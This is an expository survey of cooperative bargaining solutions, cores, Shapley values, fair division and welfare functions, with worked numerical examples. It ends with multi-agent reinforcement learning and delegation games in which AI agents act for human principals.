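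The product $x_1 x_2$ rises along the first piece and falls along the second, so the Nash solution is the corner where they meet, (30, 16). The aspiration payoffs are 50 and 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies on the line $x_2 = 0.4x_1$. This line meets the second piece at about (33.3, 13.3), where each company gets two thirds of its aspiration payoff. The egalitarian solution is where the line $x_1 = x_2$ meets the first piece, at about (17.6, 17.6). The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is largest at (50, 0).

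Now multiply company 2's utilities by three. This change of units alters what two of the rules recommend:

| Rule | Payoffs before | Payoffs after, in the new units | The same payoffs in the old units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (50, 0) | (30, 48) | (30, 16) |
| Nash | (30, 16) | (30, 48) | (30, 16) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (33.3, 13.3) | (33.3, 40) | (33.3, 13.3) |
| Egalitarian | (17.6, 17.6) | (35.3, 35.3) | (35.3, 11.8) |

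Maximizing the sum now selects the second project instead of the third. The egalitarian rule reduces company 2's payoff by a third because its gains now look larger. Both rules therefore depend on an interpersonal comparison.

### Why Nash's axioms force the product

Nothing about the product of two utilities is obviously fair. (What would a dollar times a dollar be?) Nash arrived at it from four requirements:

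- Efficiency: the rule always selects an efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if the players are in identical positions, they get identical payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a player's utilities does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the rule still selects it.

The companies' projects can illustrate the short proof that only the product satisfies all four. Scale invariance lets us choose any units, so we divide company 1's utilities by 30 and company 2's by 16 to make the point with the largest product (1, 1). The three projects are now worth (0, 1.25), (1, 1) and (1.67, 0).

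In these units, no feasible point has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Suppose that some feasible $(x, y)$ did. The players could use a lottery that gives $(x, y)$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected payoffs would be

$$\big(1 + \varepsilon(x-1)\big)\big(1 + \varepsilon(y-1)\big) = 1 + \varepsilon(x + y - 2) + \varepsilon^2(x-1)(y-1).$$

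For a small enough $\varepsilon$ this is more than 1, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$. We can enclose it in a larger symmetric set whose upper edge is part of this line. In the larger set, symmetry requires equal payoffs and efficiency requires a point on the line, so the solution must be (1, 1). This point is also in the original set, so independence requires the rule to select it there too. Converting back to the original units gives (30, 16).

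In the rescaled units, the Nash solution (1, 1) is also the egalitarian solution and the point with the largest total gain. The units were chosen to make these coincide, so the match doesn't establish that the companies benefit equally in any deeper sense.

A small change in the agreement raises the product if one side's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. Giving Jack the ball lowers Bill's gain by 2 units, or a seventh, and raises Jack's by 1 unit, or a quarter. The product rises from 56 to 60, so Jack gets the ball.

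Without the symmetry axiom, the other requirements also allow weighted versions of the rule, which maximise $(x_1-d_1)^{p}(x_2-d_2)^{1-p}$. If the players are dividing money that each values in proportion to the amount, player 1 gets a fraction $p$ of the surplus. Kıbrıs describes the weights as bargaining power. They could also represent a difference in what the players deserve, but the theory gives no way to work out that difference.

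### Independence against monotonicity

Independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. He defended it by imagining two people who agree on which bargain would be fair if they could choose any option in a large set. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options, since they weren't going to choose them anyway. The promise leaves them with a smaller set but the same fair bargain.

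Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives with one now called individual monotonicity. It requires that a player not end up worse off when new options become available that leave the other player's aspiration payoff unchanged.

The Nash solution violates this. Suppose the two companies discover a fourth project, worth (50, 14). The aspiration payoffs are still 50 and 20, and for any payoff company 1 gets, company 2 can now get at least as much as before and usually more. But the Nash solution moves from (30, 16) to (50, 14), so company 2 loses 2 units because of a discovery that improved its options. If company 2 had made the discovery, it would have had a reason to hide it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (33.3, 13.3) to about (38.5, 15.4), so both companies gain.

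A defender of Nash's solution could reply that company 1's payoff rises by two thirds while company 2's falls by an eighth, and that the companies accepted this way of trading off gains when they adopted the rule. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hide good news.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in turn, violates independence. Suppose the companies learn that the first project, worth (0, 20), is illegal. Their agreement under this rule was a lottery between only the second and third projects. But ruling out the first project still lowers Company 2's aspiration payoff from 20 to 16, which moves the solution to about (35.7, 11.4) and leaves Company 2 almost 2 units worse off.

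One could argue that this is unfair, because the first project was relevant in showing how much company 2 was giving up. But if such projects count, a company can gain by proposing ones that help only itself. If company 2 proposed a project worth (0, 30), its Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff would rise from 13.3 to 16.9, while the Nash solution would stay at (30, 16).

The proof that the new axioms lead to a single rule runs in the opposite direction to Nash's, from a smaller set to a larger one. It uses units in which $d$ is (0, 0) and both aspiration payoffs are 1, so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is some point $(k, k)$. It starts with a small symmetric set that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), $(k, k)$ and the lotteries among them. Symmetry and efficiency select $(k, k)$. Adding the rest of the feasible points doesn't change the aspirations, so by monotonicity neither player may lose.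 Because $(k, k)$ is efficient, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution stays at $(k, k)$.

No rule can combine both ideas with the other three axioms. Nash's proof leaves only the product, and the product is not monotonic.

### The price of equal gains

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, new options can still hurt a player. When the first project becomes legal again, company 1's payoff falls from 35.7 to 33.3 because company 2's aspiration has risen. A stronger axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that expanding the feasible set never hurt any player. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) studied rules that divide the gains in fixed proportions, which are equal in the egalitarian solution. These rules satisfy strong monotonicity because the players' gains always rise together, so new options can't help one player at the other's expense.

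| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes, for two players | Not always |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes |

The egalitarian solution handles changes in the options best, but it is not scale invariant, as the tripled units showed. It can also be inefficient. With the first project illegal, company 2 can get at most 16, so equal gains mean (16, 16). The second project would give (30, 16), so the companies would have to throw away 14 units of company 1's payoff to keep the gains equal.

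An obvious repair is to equalise the gains as far as possible and then give company 1 as much as it can have without reducing company 2's gain. This restores efficiency and selects (30, 16), but the repaired rule is no longer strongly monotonic. If the first project becomes legal again, the rule selects (17.6, 17.6), and company 1 loses 12.4 units because an option was added.

Even when the egalitarian solution is efficient, it can require one side to give up a great deal. If the companies tossed a coin to decide which of them chose the project, the expected payoffs would be (25, 10). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each company more than that, and with two players and a shared coin they always give each player at least as much as such a toss would. The egalitarian solution gives company 1 only 17.6. This may be right if the units measure something like hours of pain relief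 and both parties have the same claim to it, but it is harder to defend when the units measure company profits.

The companies also have selfish reasons to prefer different rules. Company 1 does best under the sum, then Kalai–Smorodinsky, then Nash, then the egalitarian rule, and company 2 ranks them in the opposite order. In 1986 Eric van Damme analysed a game in which each player proposes a rule. If the two proposals conflict, no player may get more than he asked for, and the players apply their rules again to the remaining options. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to propose the Nash rule.

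That result belongs to a research programme that Nash began. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Ariel Rubinstein's later model of alternating offers leads to the same solution when the players are very patient. Such results support the Nash solution as a prediction, but they don't show that an arbitrator should recommend it.

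### Should a weak fallback earn a smaller share?

If two parties divide an amount of money $M$, and each values money in proportion to the amount, then all three solutions agree. Each party gets its fallback plus half of the surplus:

$$x_i = d_i + \frac{M - d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

A job produces 100 dollars a day. If the employer and the worker don't agree, the employer can earn 40 dollars with a machine, and the worker, who has no savings and no other offer, gets nothing. The surplus from agreeing is 60 dollars, and splitting it equally gives the worker 30 dollars a day and the employer 70. If the worker could get 30 dollars elsewhere, the surplus would be 30 and she would earn 45 for the same work.

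Some theorists treat this sensitivity as a requirement. In *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, Lahiri (1988) proposed a solution under which an agent's payoff rises whenever its own fallback improves and the other's stays the same, and said this agrees with intuition. It surely does as a prediction, because people with other offers can hold out for more. There is also a practical reason to recommend it, since an arbitrator who ignores the fallbacks may propose a deal that one side will refuse.

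Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that a good prediction need not be a fair outcome. Workers who would otherwise starve may accept appalling wages, and being predictable doesn't make those wages just. The practical argument also has limits, because the fallbacks rule out some divisions but still leave many to choose from. In the example, the employer will accept any wage below 60 dollars. An arbitrator could treat the worker as if she had a fallback of 30 and recommend a wage of 45, and the employer would still be better off than with the machine.

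Threats make the problem worse. In the earlier example of the two firms that can earn 10 together, firm 1's commitment to sabotage changes the disagreement point from (3, 3) to (2, 0). All three solutions then change from (5, 5) to (6, 4). Firm 1 gets less than the 8 it might extort with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it still profits from the threat. To prevent this, an arbitrator would have to use a disagreement point from before the threat, which again requires judging which threats are legitimate.

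Fear of failure can also leave a player worse off, even if the fallbacks are equal. Kıbrıs considers the European Union and a candidate country that negotiate over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate may charge on EU goods while it is joining. The EU's payoff is $1 - t$, the candidate's is $t$, and both get 0 if the talks fail. All three solutions give $t = 1/2$. If the candidate is more averse to risk and its payoff is $\sqrt{t}$, the tariff falls to 1/3 under the Nash solution and to about 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The candidate ranks the possible tariffs as before, but it does worse because it is less willing to gamble on a better deal.

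The candidate can respond by hiding its aversion to risk. If an arbitrator applies the Nash rule to whatever payoff functions the two sides report, a candidate whose true payoff is $\sqrt{t}$ can report $t$ and raise the tariff from 1/3 back to 1/2. Kıbrıs shows that, in this example, each side does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports. An arbitrator therefore can't assume that the reported gains she divides are the parties' actual gains.

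All of these rules also depend only on the payoffs. Two disputes with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same solution, even if one is about medicine that the first party invented and the other is about a lottery ticket that both found in the street. Kıbrıs notes that critics such as the economist John Roemer have objected to this feature, which theorists call welfarism. If need, effort or ownership should affect the division, someone has to build them into the weights, the units or the disagreement point.

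### More than two agents

The Nash and egalitarian formulas extend easily to any number of agents, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient with more than two. Suppose that Ann and Ben must decide who gets to use a hall, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and that Carla sells the refreshments and earns 1 in either case. Everyone's aspiration payoff is 1. Ann and Ben can get at most 1/2 each by tossing a coin, so equal fractions mean (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and Carla loses half her earnings without benefit to the others. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends and modifies the rule to restore efficiency. The modified rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Ann and Ben still get 1/2 each, and Carla gets 1.

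With many agents, it also matters whether a group counts as one party or several. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses bargaining solutions to choose the rules of an auction in which one seller offers a single item to many buyers. They found that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution between the seller and the buyers as a group always achieves at least half of the largest possible total payoff, but the Nash solution, with every buyer counted separately, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of it.

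The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees each side at least half of its aspiration, because each could expect that much from a coin toss to decide whose favourite auction rules to use. The two aspirations add up to at least the largest possible total, so the two halves together are at least half of that total. By contrast, the Nash product contains one factor for the seller and one for every buyer. With 100 buyers, doubling each buyer's payoff multiplies the product by $2^{100}$, while doubling the seller's revenue multiplies it by 2. The Nash solution therefore favours low payments, even when this means allocating the item partly at random. When Babaioff and colleagues instead multiplied the seller's revenue by the buyers' combined payoff, the guarantee of half the total returned.

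Agents in a larger group can also make side deals. If three firms share the profits from a joint venture, two of them may do better by leaving together. To analyse this, let $v(C)$ be the amount that a coalition $C$ can earn on its own, in money that its members can transfer. The core is the set of divisions $x$ of the total that no coalition can improve on:

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in C} x_i \ge v(C) \;\text{ for every coalition } C,$$

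where $N$ is the set of all agents. The core may contain many divisions, one, or none. If any two of three agents can secure 1 unit between them, then every pair must get at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the agents must get at least 1.5 in total, and they have only 1. Whatever they agree on, some pair can do better by leaving.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, instead pays each agent its average contribution. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives what it adds to the earnings of those already there. With $n$ agents there are $n!$ possible orders. If $B_\pi$ is the set of agents who arrive before agent $i$ in order $\pi$, agent $i$'s expected payment is

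$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\Big).$$

This rule also follows from axioms, which require it to distribute exactly $v(N)$, give interchangeable agents equal shares, give nothing to an agent who never adds anything, and produce the same result whether agents divide two ventures separately or together.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares the core and the Shapley value in a market for gloves. Two people each have a left glove and a third has a right glove. A matched pair is worth 1, and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. The core, which shows what agents can insist on when they have competitors, contains only the division (0, 0, 1), because if either left-glove owner got anything, the other could offer the right-glove owner a better deal. The Shapley value, which gives each agent their average contribution over all orders of arrival, is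 (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The right-glove owner completes a pair unless she arrives first, and each left-glove owner completes one only by arriving second, just after her.

In *Decentralized Trading Networks*, Finster, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extended the harsh result in the glove market to networks of buyers, sellers and intermediaries in which the goods are substitutes in a suitable sense. They proved that an agent gets nothing in every core outcome if the network could achieve its largest total value without that agent. This is because prices can support any core division using any efficient set of trades, including one that leaves the inessential agent out, and an agent who doesn't trade earns nothing.

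In one of their examples, a seller can reach a buyer only through one of two traders, and a sale creates a value of 3. The core gives both traders nothing because either could leave without reducing that value. This is harsh on the traders, since the sale would be impossible if both left. The core also allows any division of the 3 between the seller and the buyer, so it doesn't resolve the bargaining problem between them. The Shapley value would give the traders 0.25 each and the seller and buyer 1.25 each.

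Even an essential agent can get nothing in the core. Finster and colleagues describe a market with two sellers and two buyers that is worth 15 in total and 14 without buyer 2. It is worth 12 without seller 1, 8 without seller 2 and 10 without buyer 1, so these three can get at most 3, 7 and 5. But seller 1 and buyer 1 can earn 8 by themselves, and seller 2 and buyer 1 can earn 12, so all three must get exactly their maximum. Their shares add up to 15, so buyer 2 gets 0 despite contributing 1. Taxing everyone's gains and sharing the revenue equally would give each agent something without changing which trades are efficient. That division is outside the core, so someone must be able to stop a coalition from leaving to avoid the tax.

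### Goods that cannot be split

The solutions so far rely on lotteries or money to reach any point on the frontier. Heirs dividing a house full of furniture may have no money to compensate each other, and may not want to decide who gets a grandmother's piano by lottery. A natural test of fairness for them is envy-freeness, which requires that no agent prefer another's bundle to its own. Each agent compares the bundles by its own preferences, so the test needs no common unit. However, Hsu (2025) points out in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that envy-freeness is often impossible to satisfy. If two people both want the only item being divided, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other.

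A weaker test is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. Alice may envy Bob, but her envy must disappear if she ignores the best item in his bundle. In Hsu's example, Alice and Bob divide two 1-dollar coins and a 5-dollar note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the other coin and the note, the division is EF1, because without the note Bob would have no more than she does. The division fails a stricter test, EFX, under which her envy must disappear whichever one of his items she ignores. If she ignores his coin, she still envies him for the note. Giving Alice both coins and Bob the note passes both tests.

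Agents can reach EF1 simply by taking turns to pick, but the result may be inefficient. Take four pieces of furniture, where the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its pieces:

| | Piano | Desk | Lamp | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If Ann picks first and each takes the best remaining piece, Ann gets the piano and the lamp, worth 8 to her, and Bob gets the desk and the chair, worth 6 to him. Bob envies Ann only because of the piano, so the division is EF1. But if Ann gave Bob the piano for the desk and the chair, her share would be worth 9 to her and his would be worth 10 to him. This trade would be a strict Pareto improvement, and neither would envy the other afterwards.

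The division after the trade is also the one with the largest product of values, 90. In 2016 Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, when the values of items add up and some division gives everyone something of value, any division that maximises the product is both efficient and EF1. It is efficient because a Pareto improvement would raise the product. It is EF1 because, if Ann still envied Bob whichever one of his items she ignored, giving her the item of his with the highest ratio of her value to his would raise her total by a larger factor than it lowered his, which would raise the product. Finding the division with the largest product is computationally hard when there are many items, so researchers have developed faster methods that find other efficient divisions satisfying EF1.

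## Maximising a welfare function

A welfare function, $W(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, scores each outcome from the agents' utilities, and the best outcome is the one with the highest score. Heirs use one when they choose the division of the furniture with the largest product of values. Unlike a bargaining solution, a welfare function doesn't need a disagreement point, and it ranks every outcome instead of picking just one.

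Maximising a welfare function suits someone who designs a system for many people. Engineers who program a city's traffic lights don't negotiate with the drivers, and it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean. But they must trade one street's delay against another's, and even minimising the total delay means choosing a welfare function.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the score should be a weighted sum of the payoffs:

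$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group's ranking does too. The group's score for a lottery is then the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group ranking places them equally.

These weak-looking assumptions rule out every group score except a weighted sum of the payoffs. The two friends can hear Bach, with payoffs (4, 1), or Stravinsky, with payoffs (2, 2). A fair coin toss between the concerts gives them expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). If a third concert gave them exactly (3, 1.5) for certain, both friends would be indifferent between it and the toss, so the two must have the same group score. The toss scores halfway between Bach and Stravinsky, so the third concert must as well.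 The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes and any odds, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking) always behaves this way. The product of the payoffs, for example, fails because it is 4 for both Bach and Stravinsky but 4.5 for the third concert. If the group ranking also favours every Pareto improvement, all the weights must be positive.

In 1953, Harsanyi gave a separate argument for making the weights equal. He imagined a person choosing between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. A rational chooser would maximise her expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in 1971 but concluded that the chooser would want the worst-off position to be as good as possible.

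### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the group ranking must follow expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. A doctor can give it to Ann, for payoffs of (1, 0), or toss a coin for it, for expected payoffs of (0.5, 0.5). The sum is 1 either way, so a doctor who maximises the sum has no reason to toss the coin. Most people think she should, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. But under the axioms of expected utility, a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either one.

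One reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is that unfair treatment itself harms Bob. On this view, Bob's payoff falls below 0 if the doctor hands Ann the dose without a toss, so the sum favours the toss. This preserves the formula, but the payoffs now have to include judgements about fairness that the formula was meant to help us make.

Diamond's view has its own difficulty, because it seems to require the doctor to keep tossing the coin forever. Once the coin has come up for Ann, she would get the dose for certain, and the doctor ranks that below another toss. The economist Mark Machina answered in 1989 that the doctor can stop, because Bob has already had his chance and it would be wrong to ignore that.

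### What the weights mean

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying player 2's utilities by three and dividing her weight by three leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two people's utility scales, and "equal weights" means nothing until the units are fixed, which requires an interpersonal comparison.

A popular way to fix the units of utility is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best outcome a utility of 1. Bach then gives the friends (1, 0.5) and Stravinsky gives them (0.5, 1), so the two concerts tie, while in the original units Bach wins by 5 to 4. But this convention is itself an interpersonal comparison, and not obviously a good one, because it gives a friend who barely cares about music the same influence as one who cares about it deeply.

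Different weights select different points on the Pareto frontier. The two companies from the previous section can choose among projects worth (0, 20), (30, 16) and (50, 0), or a lottery over them. With a weight of $w$ on company 1 and $1-w$ on company 2, the projects score $20(1-w)$, $16+14w$ and $50w$.

| Weight on company 1 | Selected payoffs |
|---|---|
| Below 2/17 (about 0.12) | (0, 20) |
| Between 2/17 and 4/9 (about 0.44) | (30, 16) |
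| Above 4/9 | (50, 0) |

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a general version of this for two players who share a machine. If the machine can choose at random between policies at the start, then a policy is efficient exactly when it maximises the weighted sum of the players' expected utilities for some pair of weights. "Efficient" here has the slightly weaker sense that no alternative is better for both players. Negotiating over the weights is therefore almost the same as negotiating over the frontier, except that at $w = 4/9$ every mixture of the second and third projects ties, and no weights single out a particular mixture. Small changes in the weights can also have large effects. Moving $w$ from 0.44 to 0.45 cuts company 2's payoff from 16 to 0.

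The result depends on the feasible set being convex. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the players can't use lotteries. The compromise (4, 4) is efficient, but maximising a weighted sum never selects it, because with weights that sum to 1 it always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. Maximising the product does select it, with a score of 16 against 0 for the others.

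### Inequality-averse functions

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a fair welfare function:

- Efficiency: every Pareto improvement raises the score.
- Impartiality: swapping two agents' payoffs leaves the score unchanged.
- Equity: moving some payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

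Economists call the equity requirement the Pigou–Dalton principle. The plain sum is efficient and impartial but not equitable, because transfers don't change it.

The generalised Gini function has all three properties. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

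Each weight depends on an agent's position in the ranking, not its identity, so the worst-off agent always gets the largest weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the function to economists' measures of income inequality. If all the weights are equal, the function becomes the sum of the payoffs, and if only $w_1$ is positive, it becomes the payoff of the worst-off agent.

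Alpha-fairness comes from network engineering, where the problem is how to share bandwidth among users. It adds up transformed payoffs, which must be positive:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_\alpha(u_i), \qquad U_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ne 1 \\[2mm] \ln u & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much inequality matters. A small gain for an agent with payoff $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 20, an extra unit for Ann counts about as much as one for Bob at $\alpha = 0$, twice as much at $\alpha = 1$, and four times as much at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 0$ the function is the sum of the payoffs. At $\alpha = 1$ it ranks outcomes by the product of the payoffs, so maximising it gives the Nash solution with the disagreement point at zero. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the worst-off agent matters.

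Here is how these functions score the two concerts:

| Function | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha = 0$) | 5 | 4 | Bach |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6 | 5.66 | Bach |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1.39 | 1.39 | Tie |
| $\alpha = 2$ | −1.25 | −1 | Stravinsky |
| Worst-off ($\alpha \to \infty$) | 1 | 2 | Stravinsky |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | Bach |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | Stravinsky |

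The friend who prefers Bach would therefore like $\alpha$ below 1, and the other would like it above 1. Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to whoever applies the method.

Both families involve interpersonal comparisons. The Gini function depends on who is worst off, which is meaningful only if the payoffs are on a common scale. Alpha-fairness is independent of the units only at $\alpha = 1$, and even there it depends on where the scales start. If both friends also get a free dinner worth 10, the payoffs become (14, 11) and (12, 12), and Bach has the higher product, 154 to 144. In practice, rewards can be negative, and then a programmer has to add a constant before using the formula. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) includes such a constant, $\nu$, in its objective. If $\nu$ is large enough, maximising alpha-fairness at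 any finite $\alpha$ is much like maximising the sum.

Another approach is to measure inequality separately and combine it with total utility. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) does this with a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets the relative importance of the two. The parameter is easy to explain to users, but if equality is given enough weight, the approach is open to the levelling-down objection.

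Unless the welfare function is a weighted sum, a designer must also decide whether to apply it to the agents' expected payoffs or to apply it to the payoffs in each outcome and then take the expectation. If the friends toss a coin for the concert, the product of their expected payoffs is $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$, but the expected product is 4. In the medicine example, the lower of the two expected payoffs is 0.5, but the worse-off patient always gets 0. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that designers must maximise the welfare of the expected returns, because maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines its fairness measures over expected returns.

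This choice agrees with Diamond, since it gives credit for a fair chance. But a system that picks one agent at random each day and gives it everything would count as perfectly equal. Commuters who use the same junctions every morning might accept that because their luck evens out, but patients who need the medicine once probably wouldn't.

### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch shows what happens when they disagree, using an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

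They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from this bet and 20 from sharing the cake, so both see the bet as a strict Pareto improvement. But a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights will never carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and has them share it if her weight is in between. Critch proves that breaking ties at the two boundaries doesn't help either.

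To reach efficiency, the robot must evaluate each player's utility by that player's own beliefs, and it must change the weights as it learns. If $P_i(o)$ is the probability that player $i$ gave to the observations $o$ so far (given the robot's actions), then the weight on player $i$ becomes proportional to

$$w_i \times P_i(o).$$

Suppose the weights start out equal. When the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Alice has 90 per cent of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. After three independent observations like this one, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. Over time, the player who predicts badly loses nearly all influence over the machine. If the players share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

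Sharing the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whichever colour appears. If both colours are equally likely, each player's expected utility is 15 from the bet and 20 from sharing. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because at least one of them is wrong, and the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Someone who wants the owners to do well, and not just to be satisfied before the colour is revealed, has a reason to refuse the bet.

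Critch's result assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither can learn anything more from the other. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. In that case, she should want his information before she bets against him.

### Delegation games and calibration

Weights also cause a problem when agents act for other people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models games in which each of several principals has one agent, and only the agents act. The agents have utilities $u^i$, the principals have utilities $\hat{u}^i$, and each group's score is its average utility.

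Agents who want exactly what their principals want, and who cooperate perfectly, can still fail to maximise the principals' welfare. Suppose that the two friends ask AI assistants to book their concert, and that each assistant ranks all outcomes and lotteries exactly as its owner does, but the second assistant's utilities are three times as large as its owner's. As before, tripling one side's utilities gives Stravinsky the higher total. The assistants maximise their total utility and book Stravinsky, so the friends get an average of 2 when they could have had 2.5.

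Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee the principals only an efficient outcome. To guarantee maximum welfare, the agents' weights also need what they call calibration. This means that the ratio $r^i = \hat{m}^i / m^i$ must be the same for every principal and their agent, where $\hat{m}^i$ is the magnitude of principal $i$'s utilities, which measures how much they vary between outcomes, and $m^i$ is the magnitude of agent $i$'s. For the friends and their assistants, the ratios are 1 and 1/3, so the condition fails.

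When the agents fall short in several ways at once, the following bound limits the damage:

$$\hat{w}_* - \hat{w}(\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1 - \mathrm{IA}^i) \;+\; r^*\Big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - \mathrm{CC})(w_* - w_0)\Big] \;+\; R(\sigma).$$

- The left-hand side is the principals' regret, the difference between the highest average utility they could have had and what they get when the agents play $\sigma$.
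- The sum measures misalignment. $\mathrm{IA}^i$ is 1 if agent $i$ has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite ones. Misalignment costs more when the principal's utilities vary more, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.
- $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the cost of individual mistakes. $w_0$ is the agents' average utility in their worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest it can be when each agent may miss its best response by a given margin.
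- $(1 - \mathrm{CC})(w_* - w_0)$ is the cost of failing to cooperate. $w_*$ is the highest average the agents could reach, and $\mathrm{CC}$ measures how much of the gap above $w_0$ they can close. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, the gap is 2, so otherwise faultless agents with a $\mathrm{CC}$ of 0.5 lose at most 1.
- $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. It can be any number between the smallest and the largest $r^i$.
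- $R(\sigma)$ is the cost of poor calibration. It disappears if all the ratios are equal. It can also disappear if all the agents have identical preferences, because then they have nothing to trade off.

For the two assistants, every term on the right is zero except $R$, which is 2/3 if $r^* = 1/3$. The friends' actual regret is 1/2, so the bound is fairly tight here.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of their four measures of alignment and capability at 0.9, and varied the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. In other simulations with unequal ratios, principals lost welfare even when their agents were perfectly aligned and reached the highest total possible for themselves.

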